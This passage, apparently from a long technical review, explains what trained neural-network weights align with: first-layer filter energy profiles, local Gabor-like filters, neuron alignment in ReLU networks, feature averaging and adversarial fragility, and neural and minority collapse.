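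With one output neuron, the gradient is a single row with a single mode, so Muon only changes its length. The first step in the two-input dataset therefore still follows (1, 0). Muon can equalise modes only when there are several outputs or hidden neurons.

In an experiment with the full optimiser, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label, and varied its brightness. With a faint pixel, gradient descent relied on the shape of the digit for longer and did better than Muon on digits without the pixel. With a brighter pixel, the result reversed, because gradient descent learnt the pixel first while Muon continued to learn both pixel and shape. The experiment comes close to testing dominant directions in a nonlinear network, but it can't show whether gradient descent follows the pixel's variance or its covariance with the label,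 because brightness raises both.

The result for simplified Muon assumes gradients computed on the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small random batches. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that the resulting noise can restore the strongest-first order. If random noise with standard deviation 1 is added to a gradient of 0.1, the sign is positive slightly more often than negative, and its average is about 0.08. For a gradient of 0.2, the average is about 0.16. Taking the sign discards the size of a single gradient, but the average over many noisy steps still reflects that size, so stronger modes again grow faster.

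In Jacobs and Burkholz's two-layer equations, the stronger modes finish earlier, but without the long delays seen in simulations. They think their simplified model of the noise may be the reason. Adding layers makes the sequence sharper. They also found that smaller batches gave vision and language models internal representations with fewer effective dimensions, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show the order of learning directly. Their equations assume whitened inputs, as those of Saxe and colleagues do, so the order they restore is set by the targets. A test of Hacohen and Weinshall's bias under Muon would have to change the variance of a direction while keeping its covariance with the label fixed.

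## Do the first filters of image classifiers reflect the labels or the images?

The first filters mostly reflect the images. The first layer of an image network ends up with nearly the same overall sensitivities whether the network trains on correct labels or random ones, and the variances of small image patches predict those sensitivities well. Labels can change these sensitivities, but in ordinary photographs the class has almost no correlation with the content of a single small patch. Variances don't explain why many first filters respond to short edges at a particular angle, because that depends on properties of images that PCA doesn't measure.

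### Energy profiles

The first layer of a convolutional network applies a set of small weight vectors, called filters, at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values each has 27 weights. The filter's output at each position is the dot product of its weights with the image patch there. No nonlinear function has acted on the image yet, so the weights fully describe what the filter computes.

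Researchers noticed early on that the first filters of different networks look alike. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how alike they are. Matching filters one by one would miss similarities, since two networks may learn the same filters in a different order or learn different mixtures of them. Chowers and Weiss therefore compare whole sets. Let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be the filters and $u_i$ the $i$-th principal component of the image patches. The energy $e_i$ is the root mean square of the filters' dot products with $u_i$:

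$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1\cdot u_i)^2 + \dots + (w_K\cdot u_i)^2}{K}}$$

The energy profile is the list of energies. Reordering the filters or mixing them by a rotation doesn't change it, and rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change its shape. The principal components of photographic patches are roughly waves, ranging from uniform brightness to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels, so the profile also shows how sensitive the layer is to coarse and fine detail.

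Chowers and Weiss trained networks from two common families, VGG and ResNet, on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives the correlations between pairs of energy profiles. All columns are for VGG11 except the third, which compares VGG11 with ResNet18.

| Dataset | Different random starts | Different first-layer widths | VGG11 and ResNet18 | Before and after training | True and random labels |
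|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.96 |

Random starting filters have about the same energy along every component. After training, their energy is highest at intermediate frequencies and low for both very coarse and very fine patterns. This could be because such filters are good for recognising objects, since coarse patterns often depend on the lighting and fine ones are often noise. Human vision is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

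### Random labels and frozen filters

Two experiments count against that explanation. In the first, Chowers and Weiss replaced the true labels with random ones. A network can still fit random labels by memorising the images, but there are no real categories for its filters to suit. The profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. Their correlations with the starting profiles were only 0.03 to 0.14, so the similarity doesn't come from filters that barely changed during training.

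In the second experiment, they trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Freezing barely changed the deeper networks' loss or accuracy on either the training or the validation images, but it made more difference in shallower networks. Random filters were evidently good enough with enough layers above them, so the need to classify well can't explain why the usual profile appears.

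Filters computed from images without labels can still make training easier. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a fast training method whose first layer whitens 2 × 2 patches. Twelve of the layer's filters are the patches' principal components, scaled so that their outputs have equal variance, and the other twelve are the negatives of these. The filters stay fixed during training, yet this layer contributed more than any other feature of the method.

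*Pre-Warm* (2026) compares ways of setting the first filters before ordinary training. Starting from the principal components of patches in the first batch improved results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but starting from copies of random patches did not, so the filters had to summarise many patches to help. On handwritten digits and house numbers, averages of clusters of patches worked better than principal components.

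Filters can also acquire such structure in networks trained without class labels. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) trained small convolutional networks with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. The first-layer filters converged to waves, and the layer's sensitivity to each frequency agreed with a theoretical prediction. On colour images, each wave responded to only one of three uncorrelated channels (roughly, brightness and two contrasts between colours).

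### From the largest component to whitening

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analyse a linear network that averages each filter's output over all positions and sums the results. The output depends only on the average patch and the sum of the filters, so every filter receives the same update. Up to constant factors, this shared change along component $i$ follows the formula for a one-layer model that starts at zero, $(b_i/\lambda_i)\left(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\right)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the patches along the component and $b_i$ is the component's covariance with the label.

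What is new is their treatment of $b_i$. If the labels have no correlation with patch content, $b_i$ would be zero in an infinite dataset. In a finite one, some classes will by chance contain slightly more of a pattern than others. This accidental covariance is typically proportional to the standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, because the same chance imbalance multiplies larger numbers along a component with more variance. Substituting it for $b_i$ gives

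$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

The random starting weights also contribute, but their contribution vanishes as those weights become smaller. The formula no longer contains the labels, so it applies to both true and random labels.

The numerator is the fraction of its final value that the weight along component $i$ has reached. Early in training it is approximately $\eta t\lambda_i$, so the energy is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and is largest along the first principal component, as in Hacohen and Weinshall's principal-components bias. As $t$ grows, the numerator approaches 1 and the energy approaches $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. (Chowers and Weiss use $\lambda_i$ for the standard deviation, so they write this limit as $1/\lambda_i$.)

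For illustration, suppose three components have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 and the step size is 0.005. Up to a common factor, the formula gives these energies:

| Steps | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

In the limit, each component's energy times its standard deviation is the same, so all three components contribute equally to the layer's output, which is called whitening. After 1,000 steps, the first two components have reached this limit but the third has not, and the profile peaks in the middle. In photographs, coarse patterns have the most variance and fine ones the least. Real networks may therefore prefer intermediate frequencies because training stops before whitening is complete.

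The formula assumes that labels are uncorrelated with the individual components and that different patches of an image are uncorrelated with each other. Chowers and Weiss checked the first assumption on CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and found correlations close to zero for every class. This is plausible, since knowing that a photograph shows a dog barely helps predict whether a given patch is brighter on its left or right side. The second assumption is false for photographs. Chowers and Weiss measured a correlation above 0.5 between colour values ten pixels apart.

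The proof also treats the size of $b_i$ as almost exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ when there are enough data. But the random scatter in that size stays at about three quarters of the average size, because both shrink at the same rate as data are added. For a single output, the formula therefore describes the typical profile over many sets of labels better than it predicts one run. The linear model also gives all the filters the same update, so it learns one filter many times over, whereas real networks learn dozens of different ones.

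### How the formula fits real networks

Despite these weaknesses, the formula describes nonlinear networks well. Its correlation with the learned profile was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on average for five ImageNet models, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. However, Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that gave the best fit, which gave the formula some freedom to match a single peak.

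They also measured whitening directly. In the output of a trained first layer, the correlation between positions ten pixels apart fell to about 0.2, compared with zero for perfect whitening. With random filters, it stayed almost as high as in the original colours.

In a stronger test, Chowers and Weiss scaled every patch by a constant along one principal component, which changed that component's variance but not its correlation with the labels. With the new variance, the formula still matched the profiles for both true and random labels.

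They then created a dataset in which the labels did matter. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy their patches had along one component and divided them into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. They repeated this with other components, and the correlation fell most when the labels depended on a component that networks trained on random labels did not use. First-layer filters can therefore adapt to a task, but ordinary object categories have little influence on them.

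The linear formula doesn't fully explain this last result. Many components are positive about as often as they are negative, and both signs count equally towards energy. Labels based on energy can therefore have almost no covariance with the component, which would leave a linear network almost nothing to learn from. A nonlinear network can respond to the size of a pattern whatever its sign, so the near-zero correlations in real photographs don't prove that patches contain no information about the class.

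### Deeper layers

A deeper layer's inputs are the outputs of the layers below, which already depend on training. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) examined such layers mainly in scattering networks. The spatial filters in these networks are fixed, so training only determines how each layer combines the filters' outputs.

Guth and colleagues describe a layer by the covariance matrix of its neurons' weight vectors. In a network with three hidden layers, about 30 of 128 directions contained what mattered for classification, and projecting the weights onto them did not harm accuracy. In a network with seven hidden layers, they tried to find the important directions without labels, using the principal components of each layer's input activations. In early layers, these were nearly as good as the best possible directions, but they were worse in deeper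 layers. The labels may have contributed even in the early layers, because the activations came from a network trained on labels.

They also followed the weights during training. Training stretched the weights of all the neurons along each leading principal direction of the final weight covariance, beginning with the largest component. It hardly changed which neurons had large or small weights along each direction. Whitening the trained weights almost recovered the random starting values.

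An individual neuron's weights in such a network therefore depend largely on their random initial values, and the covariance of the weights across all the layer's neurons captures what the layer has learnt. To test this, Guth and colleagues drew new random weights with the learnt covariances. The resulting networks reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and retraining the last layer raised this to 89%, compared with 92% for the original.

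Here, large weights tend to go with large variance in the inputs. The early stage of Chowers and Weiss's formula gives a similar pattern, while complete whitening would give the opposite one. But the networks are different, and the resemblance doesn't show that the same mechanism produces both patterns. The random-weight model failed on ImageNet at practical network widths, and a single normal distribution can't reproduce the frequency and orientation preferences of ordinary learned filters.

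The spatial filters in deeper layers can be as consistent as those in the first. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a study that grouped millions of filters from all layers of networks that use one spatial filter per channel. Most of the filters resembled a smooth bump or its derivatives, which respond to edges. This consistency alone doesn't show whether the images or the labels are responsible. Repeating the training with random labels would help separate the two explanations.

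### Descrambling

Weights in deeper layers often look like noise. In 2021, Amey, Keeley, Choudhury and Kuprov proposed "descrambling" them to make them readable. Their method multiplies a layer's weight matrix $W$ by a rotation $P$, chosen so that the layer's outputs on the data vary as smoothly as possible from one neuron to the next. An analyst then inspects $PW$. They applied the method to DEERNet, a two-layer network that recovers a distribution of distances from a spectroscopic signal. The first layer appeared to filter out a constant background and convert time to distance, and the second appeared to use a standard family of polynomials.

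Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, found an exact solution for $P$:

$$P = TU^\top.$$

A singular value decomposition of the layer's outputs before the nonlinear function gives the columns of $U$, which are the principal components of those outputs, computed without subtracting the mean. The columns of $T$ are typically waves, ordered from the smoothest to the most rapid. Descrambling therefore turns the output direction with the most variance into the smoothest wave, the next into the second smoothest, and so on. The calculation doesn't use the labels or the network's final output.

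We can write $W = USV^\top$, where $S$ contains the singular values. If the layer's inputs are white, the descrambled matrix is $TSV^\top$, so the waves in $T$ appear whatever the network has learnt. They would appear even for a random matrix, provided its singular values are distinct and it has no more outputs than inputs. Sule and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network under Saxe and colleagues' assumptions. The descrambled first layer showed the principal components of the inputs, and the second showed the random starting weights.

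They asked whether DEERNet's apparent filter also came from the data or the smoothness criterion. The eigenvectors of the physical equation behind the training signals contained patterns similar to those in the weights. They took this similarity as support for the original interpretation, but it also suggests that the patterns could have come from the inputs. Both readings can be true for DEERNet, because its task is to invert the equation that produced its inputs.

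Amey and colleagues provided better evidence by replacing both layers with the operations they had identified, which gave a working method without a neural network. Photograph classifiers have no comparable equation connecting patch variances to object names.

### Why many filters are local and oriented

When a network trains on large photographs, many of its first filters become Gabor filters, which are striped patterns in a small part of the patch. PCA on the same patches gives waves that extend across the whole patch, because any pattern is about equally likely to occur at any position. Both kinds of filter can have the same energy profile, since mixing a set of filters by a rotation may turn waves into local patterns without changing the profile. Chowers and Weiss's random-label result therefore concerns the amount of energy at each frequency and doesn't show whether random labels would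 produce the same local shapes.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, looked for the cause in artificial images. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, each connected to every pixel, to distinguish images whose brightness varied over short distances from images whose brightness varied over longer ones. They made the images by passing normally distributed random values through a function that pushed them towards two extremes, which created sharp edges. The network's accuracy exceeded 98%. The weights became concentrated in a small region for about half the neurons and formed waves for the other half.

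They then trained the network on control images that kept each class's covariance but had normally distributed values, which removed the edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but every neuron learnt waves instead of a local filter. They measured how local the filters were with the ratio $\sum_i w_i^4/(\sum_i w_i^2)^2$, which is 1 if a single weight is non-zero and about 0.001 if all 784 weights are equal in size. The ratio rose for the local neurons on the original images and stayed near zero on the control images. Covariances alone therefore don't produce local filters in this task.

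The two networks had the same test error early in training and diverged only when the local filters began to form. Covariances evidently came first, and finer statistical properties later. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an approximate equation for the weights of a single ReLU neuron on such a task:

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w.$$

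Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The second term depends only on covariances and limits the length of $w$. The function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately and depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. For small arguments, $\varphi$ is nearly the same straight line for every distribution, but for larger ones it can curve up or down, which determines whether the weights become local.

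Pixels that take only two values, +1 and −1, favour local filters most strongly. But data that aren't normally distributed don't always produce local filters. The analysis predicts that elliptical distributions, which have elliptical contours like a normal distribution's, won't produce them even when extreme values are much more common than in normal data.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, connected these findings to real photographs by applying independent component analysis (ICA) to ImageNet patches. ICA whitens the data, then looks for directions along which the data are least normally distributed. Although ICA uses no labels, its filters resembled those in AlexNet's first layer much more than the principal components did.

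Ricci and colleagues also tracked excess kurtosis, a measure of departure from a normal distribution, in the first-layer outputs of three networks. It rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just as the local filters appeared. The timing and the resemblance suggest that image statistics matter too, but the networks were learning to classify at the same time, so the labels may also have contributed.

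### Recognisable filters as evidence about the task

People can also see structure in untrained filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared an untrained first layer with first layers trained on CIFAR-10 using four learning rules. All five appeared to have patches of contrasting colours. On a score for how closely the filters resembled Gabor patterns, filters from ordinary gradient training averaged 1.99 and the random filters 1.73, each with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

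An edge filter is weak evidence about the categories a network has learnt, even when training clearly produced the filter, as in AlexNet, because photographs contain edges whatever their labels. A difference between networks trained on true and random labels would be better evidence, and Chowers and Weiss found such a difference when they tied the labels to patch energy.

A trained network's decisions can still depend on its first filters, even if the task can be solved without those particular filters. In the freezing experiment, the later layers learnt to work with random filters from the start of training. Replacing the filters after training would probably ruin the predictions, because the later layers have learnt to use the outputs of the original filters.

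## What do neurons in nonlinear classifiers line up with?

In the settings researchers have analysed, neurons tend to line up with averages over the examples of a class. Early in training, neurons in a small ReLU network turn towards the sum of one class's inputs. If a class contains several kinds of example, a neuron can end up pointing between them without resembling any of them. Neurons match class averages most closely in the last layer, but that layer receives activations instead of pixels, so its class averages aren't images.

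### Neurons turn before they grow

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign gives the class. Each neuron has a weight vector $w$ for its inputs and an output weight $v$. If all the weights start out tiny, the output is close to zero for every example, so all the examples have errors of about the same size. A ReLU neuron receives no gradient from examples for which its sum is negative. Its weights therefore move along $v\,g$, where

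$$g = \sum_{i:\; w\cdot x_i > 0} s_i\,x_i$$

adds up the examples that activate the neuron, with a plus sign for class +1 and a minus sign for class −1.

Min and colleagues assume that $|v|$ starts equal to $\|w\|$, and gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps keeps the two equal. The direction of the weights, $u = w/\|w\|$, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx \pm\,\big(g - (u\cdot g)\,u\big),$$

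where the sign is that of $v$. This rate doesn't depend on how small the weights are. The length of $w$, on the other hand, has the same slow start as in Saxe and colleagues' networks, so neurons can finish turning before they have any real effect on the output.

If $g$ were replaced by $Cu$, the bracket would be the average update in Oja's rule, which finds the first principal component. Because $g$ depends on the labels, the neuron moves toward a different direction. If every example activated the neuron, $g$ would be a multiple of $b$, the covariance of the inputs with the label, which a linear classifier follows in its first step.

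The theorem assumes that any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two of different classes a negative one. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest absolute cosine between any two examples, and $n$ the number of examples. If the weights start small enough, then after a time of order $\log(n)/\sqrt{\kappa}$, every neuron with a positive output weight is either active on all the examples of class +1 and none of class −1, or "dead", meaning that it is active on no examples and stays that way. The same holds for neurons with negative output weights, with the classes swapped. A neuron never dies if it starts out active on at least one example of the class that matches the sign of its output weight.

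The proof tracks which examples activate each neuron. Under the assumption, $g$ has a positive dot product with every $s_i x_i$. A neuron with a positive output weight can therefore start responding to an example of class +1 or stop responding to one of class −1, but never the reverse. This can happen at most $n$ times. Once these changes stop, $g$ is the sum of all the examples in the neuron's class, and the neuron keeps turning towards that sum.

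The required starting weights shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 100 examples with $\kappa = 0.25$ would need weights of about $10^{-400}$. The effect appeared in Min and colleagues' experiments with starting weights of about $10^{-6}$, so it doesn't need weights that small.

In their toy run, they trained 50 neurons on two-dimensional data that satisfied the assumption. The neurons pointed in all directions at first. By the end of the alignment phase, each was either dead or pointed close to the sum of one class's examples, and the loss then fell in two sharp drops as the neurons grew. They also trained on two examples of the same class, almost at right angles. With a cosine of 0.1 between them, every live neuron came to respond to both. With a cosine of 0.001, some neurons still pointed at a single example after 7,000 steps. The directions of the neurons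 can thus depend on how similar the examples in a class are.

Min and colleagues also trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They first subtracted the mean image, because pixel brightness is never negative and so raw images of different digits can't have negative dot products. The two class sums then add up to zero, so they are exact opposites, and both lie along the difference between the class means. The neurons aligned well with this line after about 2,000 steps.

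The alignment weakened once the loss began to fall. Min and colleagues suspect that the data didn't quite satisfy the assumption, so neurons had to fit some examples of the other class too. A linear classifier's weights also move away from the signal pattern when they start to cancel distractors, which may be the same effect. At step 15,000, the neurons' average weights, displayed as images, still resembled the average digits.

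A strong distractor breaks the assumption. The heartbeat examples (3, 2) and (2, 3) belong to different classes but have a dot product of 12. The equation for $u$ still applies, so a neuron with a positive output weight that responds to both examples turns towards their difference, (1, −1). On the way, it reaches a right angle with (2, 3) and stops responding to it. From there, (3, 2) alone would pull it back, so it settles at the boundary, along (3, −2). This direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the best linear weights but only 0.38 with (3, 2), the example the neuron responds to.

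### When a class contains several patterns

An average zero still looks like a zero because most zeros look alike. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses classes that contain several distinct clusters. The data have $k$ cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in $d$ dimensions, all of length $\sqrt d$ and at right angles to each other. Each centre belongs to one of two classes, and each example is a centre plus random noise.

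One way to classify such data is to have a separate neuron for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small weights finds a different solution. In a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, every neuron that votes for class +1 approaches the same vector,

$$w \approx \lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of clusters in that class and $\lambda$ grows during training. They call this feature averaging. Min and Vidal had conjectured it for a similar network.

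The coefficients are equal because a neuron that responds to all the clusters of its class receives updates from each of them. If the network fitted one cluster less well than the others, that cluster's examples would have larger errors and produce larger updates until the network fitted it equally well.

Such a network classifies ordinary examples almost perfectly, but small, well-chosen changes to an input can make it misclassify. Suppose there are ten clusters, five per class, in 3,072 dimensions, and each centre has a length of about 55. If an input starts at the centre of a positive cluster, subtracting slightly more than a tenth of every positive centre and adding the same fraction of every negative one makes the network give the wrong class. This change has a length of only about 17.5, whereas a classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand any change shorter than 39. In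 general, with $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, the averaging network fails at a distance of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, while a network with one neuron per cluster can withstand changes of order $\sqrt d$.

Finer labels remove the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each example's cluster, then added up the cluster probabilities within each of the original two classes. Each neuron aligned with a single cluster centre, and the network became robust up to distances of order $\sqrt d$. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because other weights can identify every cluster correctly and still be as fragile as the average. Li and colleagues constructed such weights by mixing each centre with the sum of the centres in its class, but gradient descent doesn't arrive at them.

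The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, or ten billion for ten clusters if we ignore constants. Averaging still occurred after 100 steps in the synthetic test, which used ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions, ten neurons and 1,000 examples. In this solution, a neuron has nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its class. For an exact average, each cosine would be $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. When each of the ten clusters had its own label, each neuron matched one centre. Averaging also occurred with 50,000 examples, but it depended on small steps and small starting weights. In all these variations, the centres were nearly at right angles, with cosines of at most 0.009, whereas real image patterns can overlap much more.

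For a test on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons. They used each class's average activation as its centre. With the two group labels, the new neurons aligned with all five centres in their group, while with the original ten labels they each aligned mostly with one centre. Since the activations came from a trained network, this shows how a shallow classifier treats features that already form clusters, but not that a whole image network averages patterns in pixels.

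They also trained complete ResNet18 networks on even and odd MNIST digits and on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. As they allowed larger attacks, networks trained with ten-class labels stayed more accurate than those trained with two-class labels on both datasets, and the same happened on the synthetic data. This agrees with the theory, but they didn't examine the digit networks' weights in this test. Ten labels also carry more information than two, which could improve robustness in other ways.

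Feature averaging makes it hard to say what a neuron detects. If a neuron for even digits averaged its inputs this way, its weights would look like 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 laid on top of each other. Someone who saw it respond to a zero might call it a zero detector, which is plausible but leaves out the other four digits that activate it. An explanation of a single decision can be incomplete in the same way. An input from one cluster contains only that cluster's pattern, but the attack works mostly by changing the other nine clusters' patterns, each by a tenth. An explanation based only on the pattern in the image would therefore miss most of what the output is sensitive to.

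Li and colleagues compare averaging with Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that single neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can respond to several unrelated concepts. Adding these concepts to a picture can cause CLIP to misclassify it. For example, CLIP assigned a 65% probability of "dog" to a generated picture of a cat with elephants in the background.

### Neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. Its input is $h$, the list of activations from the layer below. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens to both when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training images. They trained 480 models with three types of architecture on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of examples per class,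 and found four changes that they call neural collapse:

- The activations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, after subtraction of the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and ten have cosines of −0.11.
- Each $w_c$ becomes a multiple of the centred mean of class $c$.
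- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to $h$.

The third change is the clearest known case of weights matching class patterns. In the heartbeat data they did not match, and a formula that Webb and Lowe published in 1990 shows why the last layer differs. For fixed activations and the squared loss, the best weights are

$$W = \tfrac1C\,\dot M^\top \Sigma_T^{\dagger},$$

where the columns of $\dot M$ are the centred class means, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\dagger$ denotes an inverse that ignores directions without variance. For the two sensors, the inverse covariance turns the signal pattern (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1), the weights that cancel the heartbeat.

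After collapse, the activations no longer vary within a class, so the weights have nothing left to cancel. All the variance lies between the class means, and because these are evenly spaced, it is the same in all $C-1$ directions they span. The inverse then only rescales the means, so the weights match them. In the heartbeat example, a first layer that computed $x_1 - x_2$ would have the same effect, since the last layer would receive only the signal.

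The principal components of collapsed activations span the same space as the class means, so the class patterns lie in the space of dominant directions. But PCA can't single out any direction within that space, because the variance is the same in all of them.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two changes imply the other two, both for the squared loss and for the maximum-margin solution that training with cross-entropy (the multiclass logistic loss) approaches. This doesn't explain why the activations collapse. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Their model treats the activations $h$ as free variables and minimises the loss over them and $W$, with limits on the average squared length of each in place of weight decay. With equally large classes and cross-entropy, every best solution shows exact collapse.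 If the limit on the activations uses any power other than the square, no best solution collapses exactly.

### Rare classes share a weight vector

Unequal class frequencies can distort this geometry. Fang and colleagues gave some classes $R$ times as many examples as the others and solved their model numerically. As $R$ grew, the weight vectors of the rare classes moved closer together. Above a finite value of $R$, they became identical, an effect called minority collapse. For any given input, the network then assigns the same probability to every rare class.

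The common classes dominate the average loss, so when the total squared length of the weights is limited, using it to separate the common classes from each other lowers the loss most. Fang and colleagues proved that the differences between rare-class vectors vanish as $R$ goes to infinity. So far, it has only been shown numerically that they vanish at a finite $R$.

Real networks behaved as the model predicted. On subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven common classes and three rare ones, the predicted and measured collapse points for a VGG13 network agreed closely, and stronger weight decay caused collapse at a lower ratio. A ResNet18 with seven common classes collapsed fully at $R = 5{,}000$, which leaves one training image per rare class. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it did so at $R = 3{,}000$, or two images per rare class. These ratios are extreme compared with those Fang and colleagues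 mention for a scene dataset (about eight) and a language dataset (above one hundred). But the rare-class vectors move closer together at ratios well below those at which they coincide.

In another experiment, the rare classes had five or six images each, while the common classes had either the same number or 1,000 times as many. The extra images in the common classes made the networks less accurate on the rare ones. Repeating the rare images during training helped by varying amounts. On FashionMNIST with five common classes, it raised VGG11's accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%. With seven common classes, ResNet18 improved only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating each rare image 1,000 times balances the classes and restores equal angles in the model, but it never gave the best test accuracy.

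After minority collapse, the weight vectors for two classes coincide because both classes are rare. Someone reading the weights could wrongly infer that the network represents the classes as similar, since that is what similar vectors normally suggest.

### How general is the collapse?

Later work extended neural collapse beyond balanced image classification. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes a version for networks that predict numbers instead of classes, and also finds it in layers before the last. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises proofs that the best solutions of certain ResNets and transformers with weight regularisation approach collapse as depth increases. But in other models with several free layers, solutions with fewer dimensions have a lower loss than full collapse.

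Collapse also depends on the optimiser. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found it with Adam, which adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it, but not with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. Mixtures of the two methods had similar validation accuracy, so a network can classify equally well without collapsing. Too much weight decay can also prevent collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits stopped short of collapse when weight decay reached $5\times10^{-4}$, the value that Papyan and colleagues used for most of their networks. The same experiments produced no valid collapse on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. This was probably because the loss function was switched during training, since Papyan and colleagues had observed collapse on that dataset.

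Collapse on the training images may not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings stronger collapse accompanied worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues had found that test accuracy usually rose after training errors reached zero, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of their three networks on ImageNet. The last layer's weights therefore match the class means of the training data, and a new image may lie some distance from all of them.

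### Class patterns in feature space

When collapse does occur, the last layer picks the class whose mean activations are nearest to the image's. This description of the layer is short and faithful, but it starts from activations, and the mean of a class's activations is not an average photograph. Two images that look nothing alike can have the same activations, and a small change to an image can change its activations completely.

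Fang and colleagues' model doesn't include pixels, so the same geometry, including the match between weights and average activations, is optimal for any set of images, provided that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce the required activations. If every training photograph of a horse carried the same watermark and the network relied on it, the weights for "horse" could match the average horse activation perfectly without revealing the watermark. To find it, we would have to trace how the earlier layers turn pixels into activations.

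## Does a layer follow its inputs or what the output is sensitive to?

The weights of a trained layer usually follow the directions the network's output is sensitive to, even when the inputs vary little along them. Training builds the weights from the layer's inputs, but the errors determine how much each input contributes. The match is close in many networks, though researchers have constructed some in which it fails. Where it holds, a network that relied on a watermark would have large first-layer weights on the watermark's pixels.

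### Two matrices to set beside the covariance

If each row of $W$ is one neuron's weight vector, the matrix $W^\top W$ summarises what the whole layer responds to. For a direction $z$ of length 1,

$$z^\top W^\top W z = \|Wz\|^2,$$

which is the sum of the neurons' squared dot products with $z$. Dividing it by the number of neurons and taking the square root gives the energy that Chowers and Weiss measured along each principal component.

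To describe what the output is sensitive to, we need the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the input. This gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast the output changes as each element of the input rises. (Training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights.) The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

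The number $z^\top G z$ is the average squared slope of the output along $z$. The leading eigenvector of $G$ is therefore the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most, on average over the data. For a deeper layer, $\nabla f$ contains the slopes with respect to that layer's inputs.

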